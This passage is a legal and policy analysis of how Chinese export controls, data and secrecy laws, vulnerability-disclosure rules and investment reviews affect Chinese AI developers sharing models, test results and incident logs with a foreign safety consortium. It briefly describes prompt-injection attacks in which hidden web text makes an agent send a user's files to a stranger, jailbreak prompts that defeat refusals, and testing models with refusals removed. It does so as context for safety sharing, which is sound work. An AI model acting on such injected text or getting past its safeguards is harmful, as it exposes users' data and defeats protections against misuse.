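1. They transfer ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for example by assigning intellectual property.
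2. They license technology from inside China for use abroad.
3. The owner of technology in China, or whoever actually controls it, changes to a foreign party.
4. MOFCOM explicitly requires registration in some other case, by a notice or similar means.

The third goes beyond exporting in the usual sense. China Money Network reports that Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, expects the duty to affect cross-border investments and corporate deals as well as technology sales.

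Licensing is the most relevant of the four to a safety consortium. A Chinese company that lets foreign members use its unpublished code or weights is licensing them for use abroad, whether or not anyone pays. It would have to report the recipient, the recipient's country, the technology's intended use and the export's value. A company may combine several technologies on one form if they go to the same recipient at the same time, but should otherwise file separately. Sending weights directly to six member companies could therefore take six registrations, while sending them to one shared body might take one.

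The announcement requires registration rather than a licence. It contains no waiting period, no grounds for refusal and no separate penalty for failing to register. For now, even exports of technologies that the draft would prohibit need only be registered, unless the existing catalogue or another law already restricts them. A company would still be unwise to register such an export and then go ahead, because it would have told MOFCOM what it planned to send and to whom, and the ministry could still seek a temporary ban.

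### What falls outside the controls

A MOFCOM spokesperson explained the draft's limits in answers that 华尔街见闻 reprinted in *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Officials mainly consider whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. A company would not be exporting large-model technology if it used a restricted model to offer foreigners API access, apps, websites or online software, or if it offered a lightweight version that runs on the user's own device.

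Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. A company that installs the model on a cloud service it owns could get an automatic licence, because the ministry considers the risk easier to control.

The exclusion for API access leaves two cases unclear. The spokesperson was asked about the rules after the final list takes effect, and the main text of the announcement does not mention APIs. Companies probably don't have to register API access in the meantime, since it would be strange to require registration for something officials don't plan to control. The answer also covered only restricted models. Global Times describes the ban on models trained on core data as a ban on exporting their "core technologies", which suggests that services based on these models could continue, but the spokesperson did not confirm this.

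The main text excludes AI technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. According to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), models that developers have already released are outside the controls, while new open releases can get an automatic licence. The spokesperson described automatic licensing as, in effect, permission on filing. It would also be available for joint research that uses overseas resources, work on international standards, computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, and having chips made in foreign factories.

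### The July talks and the ministry's case

The exclusions closely match what Chinese AI companies sell abroad, and the companies had a chance to argue for them. In the July talks that Reuters reported, officials raised possible limits on overseas access to the most advanced models. Under such limits, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu could have lost foreign customers, who mostly use their models through APIs and apps. Foreign safety testers could also have lost all access to new Chinese models. The October draft instead controls technology transfers.

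The spokesperson said that research institutes and industry bodies had also assessed the plans, but did not describe the companies' objections. The companies probably objected to losing foreign customers, and the exclusion for API access suggests that officials listened. The provisions for computing centres abroad and foreign chip factories also seem to address specific business concerns. Still, officials may have raised limits on access in July only to hear the reaction, without planning to impose them.

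The ministry argues that the great majority of AI technology would remain free to export. Most entries have specific thresholds, the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies, and the ministries promise to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. Leonhard Xu, a consultant at Sinolytics in Berlin, similarly told the press that an export control is not a ban in most cases.

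The ministry is probably right about AI technology as a whole. Most models are far smaller than two trillion parameters, and most companies have nothing in the global top ten. But a safety consortium would invite Chinese developers because they build the few systems that are that large or rank that high. The share of leading models above the size threshold is also likely to grow as developers build larger ones, unless the ministries raise the threshold. The ministries have promised adjustments but given no timetable.

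### Kimi K3 and an unreleased successor

Kimi K3 is above the size threshold, so its core technology would be restricted if Moonshot had kept it private. But its weights are already public, which puts them outside the controls. Members of a consortium could download and test them and compare results with Moonshot, without Moonshot needing an export licence for the weights. 荣 expects the same for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open version of Qwen3.8-Max. ERNIE 5.0 is also above the threshold, but Baidu has not released its weights, so the exemption would not apply.

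The exemption covers only what Moonshot has published. Releasing the finished weights does not make the training code, the choice of training data or the earlier checkpoints public. Suppose a foreign tester found that Kimi K3 gives dangerous help with some task and asked Moonshot which stage of training caused this. Moonshot could discuss anything in its published papers, but a full answer might contain training know-how that the draft would restrict.

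Now suppose that Moonshot has trained a successor with three trillion parameters and has not released it. The rules would depend on what it did with the model:

| What Moonshot does | Under the registration duty | Under the draft list, if adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Offers API access from servers in China | Probably nothing to register | No licence |
| Publishes the weights | Registers first | Automatic licence |
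| Installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Probably registers first | Automatic licence |
| Sends the weights privately to a consortium | Registers first | Ordinary licence, unless an exception applies |

The registrations that DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly completed in October are already a precedent for publishing.

It would therefore be easier for Moonshot to give the weights to everyone than to a few safety testers. This makes sense as industrial policy, because an open release attracts users and developers to Chinese models, while a private transfer may only help competitors. But if the aim is to prevent misuse, the draft restricts the safer option, since a company can ask a few testers to delete their copies but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing is also most useful before release, when the developer can still fix what testers find. The draft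 is strict about misuse in its entries on malicious code and software flaws, but for general-purpose models the ministries seem to have put the growth of open-source AI ahead of preventing misuse.

### API access for foreign testers

Under the draft, API access is the easiest thing for a consortium to get of those it might want from an unreleased model. Foreign testers could send questions to a model on servers in China without the weights leaving the country. This is enough for many safety tests, such as trying to get a model to explain how to make a weapon or checking how it behaves when given tools.

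Some tests need deeper access to the model. Testers may want to train it further, examine its internal calculations, or use a version without its usual refusals to see what it could do if someone removed them. A company could offer all of this remotely without sending the weights abroad, so by the spokesperson's main criterion it should not count as an export. But the spokesperson was talking about ordinary commercial services. Detailed access to a model's internal calculations reveals much more about how it works, and a careful company would ask the ministry before providing it.

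A developer that served foreign testers from its own data centre in Singapore would first have to send the weights there, which the draft treats as an export with an automatic licence. That licence would not apply if the testers wanted to run the model on their own machines.

### A private transfer of weights

Sending unreleased weights to a consortium is at the other extreme. The developer only has to file the form before sending them under the registration duty. Under the final list, it would need a letter of intent before negotiating the transfer, as well as an ordinary licence.

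The developer might argue that it qualifies for an automatic licence because the work is joint research using overseas resources. That would fit the exception's wording fairly well if a consortium provided the computers and the members tested the model together. It might fit the purpose less well, because the other exceptions mostly help Chinese companies get something from abroad, such as chips or computing power, while here the most valuable thing exchanged would go abroad. The standards exception seems even weaker grounds for a licence, unless the tests were part of writing an international standard.

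The developer could also avoid transferring the restricted technology by keeping the weights on a computer in China and letting testers work on them there, remotely or in person. The testers would have to trust that the developer had given them the right model, but they could examine it much more closely than an ordinary API allows.

### Unpublished safety methods

The draft is less clear about safety methods, because "training know-how" could cover a great deal. A method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests is training know-how. If Moonshot developed it for a model with three trillion parameters, it could count as part of that model's core technology, even if it would work equally well on a small one. If Moonshot developed and used it only on a small model outside the top ten, the entry shouldn't apply.

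Companies could therefore develop and demonstrate a method on a small model and share that version, without the settings they use for their largest model. Foreign members would get the idea but would have to find out for themselves how well it works at full scale, which is often what they most want to know.

Methods for testing models are easier to share. A set of questions that checks whether a model will help with a biological weapon does not tell anyone how to train a large model, so the entry on core technology probably doesn't cover it (though laws on secrets or weapons might). Cybersecurity tests are the main exception, because the draft has entries on software flaws and malicious code. A report that describes only a flaw a model found probably counts as a product of the technology, and the ministry has put such products outside the controls. The program and instructions that led the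 model to the flaw may not count as a product. If a test had the model write malware that keeps changing to avoid detection, the method could fall under the prohibited entry on malicious code, and no licence would be available.

A company could also publish its method. Releasing the code openly would qualify for an automatic licence, even if the method was restricted. The rules for a new academic paper are less clear. The announcement excludes technology that papers have already made public, but the spokesperson's list of automatic licences mentions only open-source releases, not first publication in a paper. Officials may well intend to treat papers and code releases alike. Publishing only helps with methods that are safe to make public. A new way of getting past a model's safeguards is usually unsafe to publish, at least until developers have fixed the weakness, and it is one of the main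 things that members of a consortium would want to share privately.

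## Data and secrets that may not leave China freely

A safety report that needs no export licence may still contain information that cannot legally leave China. The catalogue covers technology, but the CAC, the police and the state security agencies enforce separate laws on data and secrets. These laws matter most when a consortium's members exchange test results and incident reports, because such material often comes from real users and attacks.

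### Five kinds of protected information

| Class | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | Anything recorded about an identified or identifiable person, except anonymised information | The company, applying the legal definition |
| Important data | Data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if someone leaked, altered or misused it | Ministries and regions, through lists and notices |
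| Core data | Data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, people's livelihoods or major public interests | The state, under stricter rules |
| State secrets | Matters of national security and interest that a state body has formally classified, for a set time and a limited group of people | State bodies with the power to classify |
| Work secrets | Matters that state bodies produce or obtain in their work, which are not state secrets but would do some harm if they leaked | The state bodies themselves |

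The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, has stricter rules for "sensitive" personal information. This includes health, financial, biometric and location records, and anything about children under 14.

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, sets out the categories of important data and core data. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) of the law, data means any information record, electronic or not, so a printed test report counts. If a company breaks the core-data rules in a way that endangers national security, officials can fine it 2 million to 10 million yuan (about $280,000 to $1.4 million) and shut down its business. The October draft would similarly ban the export of models trained on core data.

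Information becomes a state secret only when a state body classifies it. The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, keeps three levels of secrecy and lists science and technology among the fields that can contain secrets. An AI company will rarely classify anything itself, but it may hold state secrets if it works for the military or a ministry. Nobody may send state secrets abroad without approval, and the Criminal Law allows life imprisonment in the most serious cases.

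The 2024 revision also added work secrets to the law, leaving the details to separate rules. If a Chinese government institute tests a developer's model and treats the findings as a work secret, the developer may not be free to share them, even though they are about its own product.

### Who decides what counts as important data

The Data Security Law requires each ministry and region to draw up its own list of important data, under a national coordinating body. A company could spend years unsure which of its data counts as important, but Article 2 of the CAC's March 2024 *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (translated by Hao, 2024) gives companies some protection. A company need not treat data as important when applying to export it unless officials have told the company that the data is important or have said so publicly.

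The protection isn't complete, because the same article requires companies to identify and declare important data "in accordance with relevant provisions". The CAC addressed this in answers that appear in English in Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy*. The CAC referred companies to an appendix of a 2024 national standard and repeated that they need not declare data that nobody has notified or published as important. Until a company receives a notice, it therefore has a fairly strong case for not declaring its data.

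The published lists suggest how officials think. For the car industry, Beijing's free-trade zone list (2025) includes images of a vehicle's surroundings that show military areas, traffic flow figures, and data on how a region's charging network is running. A foreign government could learn very little from one car's route but a lot from the routes of all the cars that visit an army base. Officials could reason the same way about chatbots, since the questions that engineers at state companies ask might together reveal what those companies are building. AI was one of the five industries in Beijing's first list, in 2024.

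Since 20 August 2026, a company that handles important data must also assess its data risks every year and report the results to the state. Xinhua reported that the CAC collects these reports and shares them with the police and state security authorities, among others. The Data Security Law requires the reports to describe how the company handles its important data, so a company that regularly transfers such data to a consortium would have to disclose the transfers.

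### What the Counter-Espionage Law adds

A revision of the Counter-Espionage Law took effect in July 2023. The old definition of espionage covered stealing, buying or illegally providing state secrets and intelligence. The new one adds "other documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests. The law doesn't list them, and it can cover material that nobody had classified in advance.

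On a natural reading, an engineer who shares a file lawfully isn't "illegally providing" it, so the law shouldn't treat a permitted exchange as espionage. But state security officers decide what relates to national security, and they may do so after the exchange. Although a company can count the users whose records it sends abroad, it can't be sure how an officer would regard a report that its model is good at breaking into power-grid software. It will probably take more care with that report than the data rules alone require.

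### The lawful routes out

Data that contains neither personal information nor important data can, in principle, leave freely. For the rest there are three routes.

The strictest requirement is the data-export security assessment. The company applies through its provincial cyberspace office, which checks the papers within five working days. The CAC then has seven working days to accept the application and normally up to 45 more to decide it, so the whole process can take about eleven weeks. Approval lasts three years and can cover a continuing flow of data. A consortium could therefore use one assessment for an ongoing exchange, if the member could say in advance what it would send.

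Important data can leave China with the CAC's approval, but few companies had asked to send any by March 2025. The CAC had completed 298 assessments by then, of which 44 involved important data, according to the answers that Geopolitechs translated. It refused seven of those 44, or 15.9 percent, and approved 325 of the 509 individual data items, or 63.9 percent. Unless the seven refused applications were unusually large, officials must have removed items from some of the others before approving them.

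The second route, for personal information only, is the standard contract. The Chinese company signs the CAC's template with the foreign recipient and files it with the provincial CAC office. The recipient must agree to answer the Chinese regulator's questions and cooperate with its inspections, and an American AI company might well refuse.

A company can seek certification instead of signing the contract. Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity 2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that the certification rules took effect on 1 January 2026. A professional body certifies either the Chinese company or the foreign recipient, and the Chinese company can then send personal information abroad within the certified scope. A consortium with its own legal entity could in principle seek certification once instead of having every member sign a contract.

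The amount of data determines the route. These are the thresholds for most companies, counted from 1 January each year:

| What the company sends abroad | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Any important data | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal information of 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information of 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal information of 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
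| Sensitive personal information of fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal information of fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three |

Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as major telecoms and power networks, need an assessment before sending any personal information or important data abroad, unless an exemption applies. Officials decide which companies are operators and notify them.

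These thresholds date from March 2024 and are much looser than the earlier ones. Under the 2022 rules, any company that handled the personal information of more than a million people needed an assessment to send any of it abroad. This would have included the companies behind every popular chatbot. A company also needed an assessment if it had sent abroad the ordinary personal information of 100,000 people since the start of the previous year.

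Later rules have not changed the thresholds. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still says that sending ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people abroad requires none of the three routes. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Introduces Simplified Personal Information Protection Regime* finds that new rules for small companies barely change the duties on sending data abroad. Rules can be looser in free-trade zones, where a company needs none of the three routes for data that isn't on the zone's list.

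Even when a transfer falls below every threshold, the company must notify the people whose data it is sending, obtain their separate consent where the law requires it, and assess the effect on their privacy.

### Benchmark scores and academic cooperation

Benchmark scores are easier to provide than anything else a consortium requests. Suppose Zhipu tests a model on 500 questions about dangerous biology and wants to tell the other members that the model answered 310 correctly. Because the score identifies nobody, Zhipu needs none of the three routes unless officials have listed such results as important data.

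Article 3 of the 2024 rules exempts data produced through "academic cooperation", trade, transport and cross-border manufacturing, provided that it contains no personal information or important data. Such data could already leave freely, so the exemption mainly confirms what companies may do, and a consortium of companies wouldn't need to prove that its work is academic. It does give companies more certainty, since an official who wanted to hold up a table of scores would have to explain which protected class it belonged to.

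The exemption applies only to the three data routes, so a firm may still need a technology export licence or permission to disclose a secret. If Zhipu ran the test for a ministry, using the ministry's own questions, the score might be a work secret or even a state secret. State security officers could also take an interest in a hacking score if the targets were real Chinese systems. Tests on invented targets avoid this problem and are usually just as informative.

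### A log of harmful conversations

A log of conversations in which users sought dangerous help would be more useful than a score because it shows what people try, but it is also much harder to send out of China.

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to export a log of conversations with 15,000 users in China, 600 of whom mention their own illnesses. The total is well under the limit of 100,000, but the log contains sensitive information about those 600 users, so the developer needs a standard contract or certification. If 10,000 of the users had disclosed something sensitive, it would need a security assessment. The count also includes everything else the company has sent abroad since January, so a modest log could take it over a threshold because of data that other departments had exported.

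Deleting the names from a log may not make it anonymous, because people often identify themselves in what they write. Chinese law counts information as anonymous only if nobody can identify the person from it or reverse the anonymization. The CAC also regards data on a server in China as exported if people abroad can look it up or download it. In this respect the data rules are stricter than the October draft, which does not control API access.

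The developer has two easier ways to share most of what the log contains. It could extract the prompt that got past the model's safeguards and discard the rest of the conversation. The prompt is useful to other developers regardless of who wrote it, and it is no longer personal information once it contains nothing about the author. Staff could also rewrite the conversation from scratch, keeping the technique and inventing everything else. Both methods remove evidence about the attackers, such as whether the same group tried several models.

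The developer could also share its overseas users' conversations. Article 4 exempts personal information that a company collects abroad, processes in China and sends out again, as long as it adds no Chinese personal information or important data. A chat between a user in Paris and a server in Hangzhou seems to count as collected abroad, though this isn't certain. European privacy law would still apply.

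### An unfixed flaw in an agent

MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued separate rules on security vulnerabilities in July 2021, and they took effect that September. A company that learns of a vulnerability in its own network product, whether hardware or software, must report it to MIIT within two days and fix it promptly. If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, the company must also tell that supplier immediately.

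People who find a flaw in a product may not publish it before the maker has a fix, unless they have discussed it with the maker and reported it to MIIT and the police ministry. They also may not publish tools designed to exploit the flaw, or share details of unpublished flaws with any foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker.

In November 2021 an Alibaba cloud engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that much of the world's software uses, and told the American foundation that maintains the program. The rules allow this, since the foundation was the maker. But MIIT heard about the flaw from others about two weeks later, and in December it suspended Alibaba's cloud business for six months from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats. The penalty was mild, but it showed Chinese companies that the ministry expects to be told about serious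 flaws early.

The rules predate today's AI agents and don't define a vulnerability, so how far they apply depends on the flaw:

- A bug lets a web page run code on the computer of anyone using the agent. This is an ordinary software vulnerability, and the rules clearly apply.
- Hidden text on a web page persuades the agent to send the user's files to a stranger. The weakness is partly in the model rather than the code around it, but the agent is a software product and the result is a security breach. The rules probably apply.
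- A cleverly worded request gets the model to explain how to make a poison. Nobody has broken into anything, and most security engineers would call this a failure of the model's safeguards. The rules probably don't apply, though officials could argue otherwise.

Suppose Moonshot finds the hidden-text flaw in its own agent and wants to warn a consortium before it has a fix. It has two days to tell MIIT. The other members are foreign organisations that didn't make the agent, so the ban on telling them about unpublished flaws seems to apply. Moonshot would have only a weak argument that the ban doesn't cover a confidential warning because it is part of an article on publishing flaws. A ban on telling foreigners about unpublished flaws would do very little if it applied only to publication.

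If the same trick works on other members' agents, Moonshot could do better by telling each member about the flaw in its own agent, since that member is the product's maker. Testing each product and writing to each company separately would be slower than sending everyone a single warning, but the warnings would reach the people who can fix the problem.

Waiting for a fix works well for ordinary bugs, which companies can often repair in days or weeks. But developers have no complete fix for hidden-text attacks and can only make them harder, so a flaw of this kind could stay unpublished, and therefore off limits to foreign members, for a long time. Publishing a restricted training method makes it easier to share, but the law also limits the publication of these flaws.

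If a foreign member warned a Chinese member about a flaw that also affected the Chinese member's product, the Chinese member would have to tell MIIT within two days. An American company might withhold such warnings, reasonably fearing that they would reach the Ministry of State Security and help Chinese hackers before everyone had a fix. For software flaws, this may be a bigger obstacle to sharing than the ban on what Chinese members can send.

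Reports of actual attacks raise a similar problem. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* describes changes made partly in response to risks from AI. Under the reporting rules in force since November 2025, most companies must report a fairly serious incident to the authorities within four hours. A company can still tell a consortium, but the government will usually know first and can ask the company to say nothing. The amended Cybersecurity Law also applies to more conduct abroad. According to Conventus Law, foreigners can now be liable for any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, whereas officials previously had to show serious consequences. A foreign consortium member might have to consider this liability before publishing a working attack on a Chinese AI agent.

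### Foreign police, courts and safety institutes

Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign "justice or law enforcement institutions" without official approval. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar ban. There is no minimum amount and no exception for harmless data, so a Chinese company would need approval to send even a benchmark score to the FBI. The fine is 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million (about $700,000) if the consequences are serious. Officials can also fine the managers responsible.

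A state-run safety institute is probably not a law enforcement institution. The American institute, CAISI, is part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department, tests models by voluntary agreement and can't punish anyone. Britain's AI Security Institute is also a research body inside a ministry. If "law enforcement institution" has its ordinary meaning, a Chinese developer wouldn't need approval under Article 36 to give either institute a test report.

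A company might still hesitate to send a report to the U.S. Commerce Department. The Chinese term for law enforcement often includes regulators that inspect and fine companies, as well as the police. The department also enforces the controls that keep advanced chips out of China, so a Chinese official might not care much which of its offices received the report. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021), written before the law took effect, said the restriction might extend to foreign parties gathering evidence for civil disputes. If lawyers took that possibility seriously, a cautious company would ask before sending data to any foreign government body.

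Data could also reach the police indirectly, for example if a Chinese company sent a report to a private consortium and an American member passed it to the FBI. Article 36 covers the Chinese company's own disclosure, so the company probably wouldn't break the law by accident, but its position would be worse if it knew that members routinely shared such reports with the authorities. A consortium could ban members from passing reports on voluntarily, but it couldn't promise that an American company would defy a court order.

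### Enforcement and the DeepSeek and Moonshot inquiry

The CAC has stepped up enforcement of these rules. Chambers reports that it has set up a Data Security Division with enforcement powers and expects more cases in 2026. Regulators also pursue small failings. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025) mentions that the Qingdao office penalised a technology company for failings that included not fixing vulnerabilities promptly. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application over data security* (2026) records that on 6 July the CAC announced the first results of an investigation involving the AI developers Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Xiyu, the company behind MiniMax.

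The case most relevant to a safety consortium began on 10 September 2026, when the American company Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI companies of using fake accounts to collect answers from its model Claude and train their own models on them. Anthropic also alleged in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. It said Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period, while customers believed that Moonshot's model Kimi was answering them.

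Anthropic described some of those requests. One Moonshot user, whom it judged likely to be linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance records about a single person. The records came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. An engineer working for a state-owned enterprise had revealed internal code and working passwords from several Chinese companies. DeepSeek passed on requests from, among others, engineers building a case-management system for a city police force.

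On 22 September, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the CAC was investigating both companies. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that the regulator had summoned all seven companies and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. Neither had commented publicly, and the CAC had not decided on any penalty. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, relayed that officials had visited both companies' offices to find out how serious the leak was, and feared that it had exposed military, police and company data to the United States.

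The CAC seems to have cared more about what the companies had sent to an American model than about how much they took from it. One of the reporters who broke the story wrote that the regulator concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. Alibaba had taken far more. By Anthropic's count, it had collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude, compared with about 23 million for Moonshot and 12 million for DeepSeek.

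DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly sent raw requests in bulk, without telling their customers or, it seems, checking what the requests contained. A consortium would instead ask its members to share a few hundred selected attacks under an agreement, and the inquiry is not evidence that the CAC would punish that. But a log of harmful conversations could contain the same kind of material, since the people who misuse a chatbot may include soldiers, police officers and engineers at state companies. A developer would have to read every conversation before sending it, and might still miss something that a foreign reader would recognise.

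Chinese companies also saw Anthropic make the leak public by examining the requests and publishing its findings. Anthropic said that it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate. The company is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, so a Chinese developer could expect to meet it in any consortium that grew out of that group. Other Chinese AI companies have responded to the inquiry by starting their own audits, according to *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (Rahmoune, 2026).

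## State review of foreign ownership, investment and overseas entities

A Chinese developer that joined a safety consortium would form a legal tie with a foreign organization, even if it shared no restricted technology or protected data. China's government reviews some of these ties under its investment rules. The rules mostly concern takeovers and overseas projects, so it isn't obvious how they apply to a consortium. But in 2026 officials used them to undo an American company's purchase of an AI start-up that had already left China, and a State Council regulation now covers more investors and more kinds of transaction.

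### Who reviews what

| Power | What triggers it | Who decides | What officials may order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment security review | A foreign investor gains control of a Chinese business in an important field, such as key technologies or internet services, or invests in defence | An office inside the NDRC, which the NDRC and MOFCOM lead jointly | Conditions, a ban, the sale of shares or assets, or a return to the position before the deal |
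| Approval or filing of outbound investment | An investor in China acquires ownership, control, management rights or related interests abroad | The NDRC or provincial authorities, with a parallel MOFCOM procedure | Fines, an end to the investment, a forced sale, or a ban on investing abroad for one to three years |
| Outbound security review | An investment abroad, or the sale of assets held there, may affect national security | The NDRC and MOFCOM, with other departments | No published list yet; defying a decision can bring a fine, a forced sale or the same ban |
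| Countermeasures | A foreign organisation breaks off normal dealings with Chinese firms or discriminates against them | Departments of the State Council | Bans on trade, investment and entry, and a ban on cooperation by anyone in China |

The foreign investment security review dates from 2021 and resembles the American review of foreign takeovers. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that the parties must file before they carry out a deal. Officials then have 15 working days for a preliminary review, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review, which they can extend. A full review would take about five months without an extension.

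The definition of control includes an investor with less than half the shares if it can materially influence the company's business decisions, staffing, finances or technology. The review applies to investments, however, and a consortium that had put no money into a Chinese company would not be an investor in any ordinary sense, even if its power to order members to hold back a dangerous model gave it some influence over their technology. The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 entry criteria raise even less difficulty because they let each member decide whether to delay a release.

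### The Manus case

A Chinese team founded the start-up Butterfly Effect in 2022. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. The company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

In May 2025 the venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and moved to Singapore. The move had to do with American rules as well as Chinese ones, because re-incorporating in Singapore allowed Manus's parent company to avoid American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI companies.

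By the end of the year Manus had $100 million in annual recurring revenue, according to DeepLearning.AI's *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. Meta bought the company on 29 December for about $2 billion and began building Manus's technology into the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

Chinese officials responded within days. On 8 January 2026, a MOFCOM spokesperson said the ministry and other departments would evaluate the deal, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). The NDRC opened a security review the same month, citing possible data transfers and foreign ownership of services that operate in China. By March, officials had barred two of the founders from leaving the country.

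The NDRC issued the one-line decision on 27 April. *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (The Next Web, 2026) identifies the issuing body as the NDRC's office for foreign investment security review. The NDRC said it would "prohibit foreign investment in Manus in accordance with laws and regulations" (translation quoted in Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*) and told the parties to withdraw from the deal.

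Meta complied, although it had owned Manus for four months. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase out the product, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). The article also reports that Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since the sale.

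### The legal grounds and the limits of moving abroad

The NDRC's notice cited "laws and regulations" without saying which ones the deal had broken, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026). The office that issued the notice handles foreign investment in China, but The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that Chinese authorities had accused the parties of breaking unspecified rules on outbound investment, which is a different area of law. Earlier decisions don't help explain the reasoning, since this was the review body's first publicly disclosed prohibition, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

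Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe with no role in the case, infers several plausible reasons for officials' concern. Manus had developed much of its agent technology in China, so handing it to Meta might have required an export licence. Its systems reportedly relied on data connected to China. Officials probably also saw Manus's move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid Chinese rules, and didn't want a leading Chinese AI company to strengthen an American competitor.

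Zhou also explains how a review of investment in China could cover a company in Singapore. The review applies to both direct and indirect investment, and officials look at where the parent company is registered, where the company developed its technology, where its key people come from, and where its data and operations are. Because the NDRC gave no reasons, outsiders cannot tell which of these links was enough. A company that Chinese founders started in Singapore, and whose product they built there, might be outside the review's scope.

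A developer with most of its engineers in China could not reliably escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving its headquarters to Singapore, even after a sale had closed. The Manus case is strong evidence that Chinese officials think they can control such companies. It is much weaker evidence that they would object to one joining a consortium, because Manus sold its whole business to an American competitor, whereas a consortium member keeps its business.

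### American capital

Officials also became warier of American investments short of full acquisition. In April 2026 the NDRC said it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies much more closely, particularly to curb American investment, according to DeepLearning.AI. Analysts cited by The Jerusalem Post thought the Manus case would discourage Chinese companies from transferring stakes to foreigners without Beijing's approval.

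Officials have reportedly told AI developers to seek approval before taking American capital. The instruction would be unwritten, and the evidence for it is thin. It would also go beyond the 2021 review measures, which outside the defence sector require a filing only when the foreign investor gains control. A fund buying 3 percent of Moonshot with no special rights, for example, would not normally trigger a filing.

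A consortium does not buy shares in its members, but it might offer them research grants or free computing time. A company that believed it needed state permission to accept American money would probably ask about a grant too.

### Order No. 837

The State Council approved its regulation on outbound investment on 17 April, before the NDRC's decision on Manus, according to Freshfields' *PRC's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026). The ministries responsible told Xinhua that the regulation was already in the State Council's 2025 legislative plan. Many nevertheless linked it to Manus when it appeared on 1 June, five weeks after the NDRC's decision.

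Article 2 of the order (English text: Xinhua's *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment*) defines outbound investment as acquiring, directly or indirectly, ownership, control, management rights or "other related rights and interests" in enterprises or assets abroad. The investor does this by contributing assets or equity, or by providing financing, guarantees or similar support. Investors include companies, other organisations and individuals living in China. The NDRC and MOFCOM have yet to write the detailed rules for individuals.

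#### Staff, guidance and training

Article 13 forbids investors to export prohibited technology, or restricted technology without permission, when investing abroad. It also bars them from transferring such technology by sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work there, giving technical guidance across the border or arranging training.

Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. Morrison Foerster's *China’s ODI Rules Just Changed* (2026) argues that it closes a gap, because earlier rules concentrated on formal licences, technical services and the delivery of controlled items, and did not explicitly cover moving engineers abroad. Lan, Wang and Xie (2026) write in *《国务院关于对外投资的规定》重点条款的深度解读*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, that the older definition of technology export could already cover such transfers, at least in theory. They think Article 13 creates no new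 licence but makes the existing duty harder to evade and gives officials a separate basis for penalties. Rajah & Tann Asia also finds no new approval regime.

Han Kun's reading fits the text better than the Jerusalem Post's description of the order as a ban on moving talent abroad in sensitive sectors without approval, because Article 13 depends on the technology rather than the sector. Article 13 does not prevent ByteDance from sending three engineers to Singapore to teach colleagues an unrestricted way of testing chatbots, but once the October draft becomes final, ByteDance will need a licence if they teach the training know-how behind a model above the draft's thresholds.

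Article 13 also applies only to outbound investment, so it does not cover an engineer on loan to a consortium in which the employer has invested nothing. The ordinary technology export rules still apply to such a loan.

#### The outbound security review

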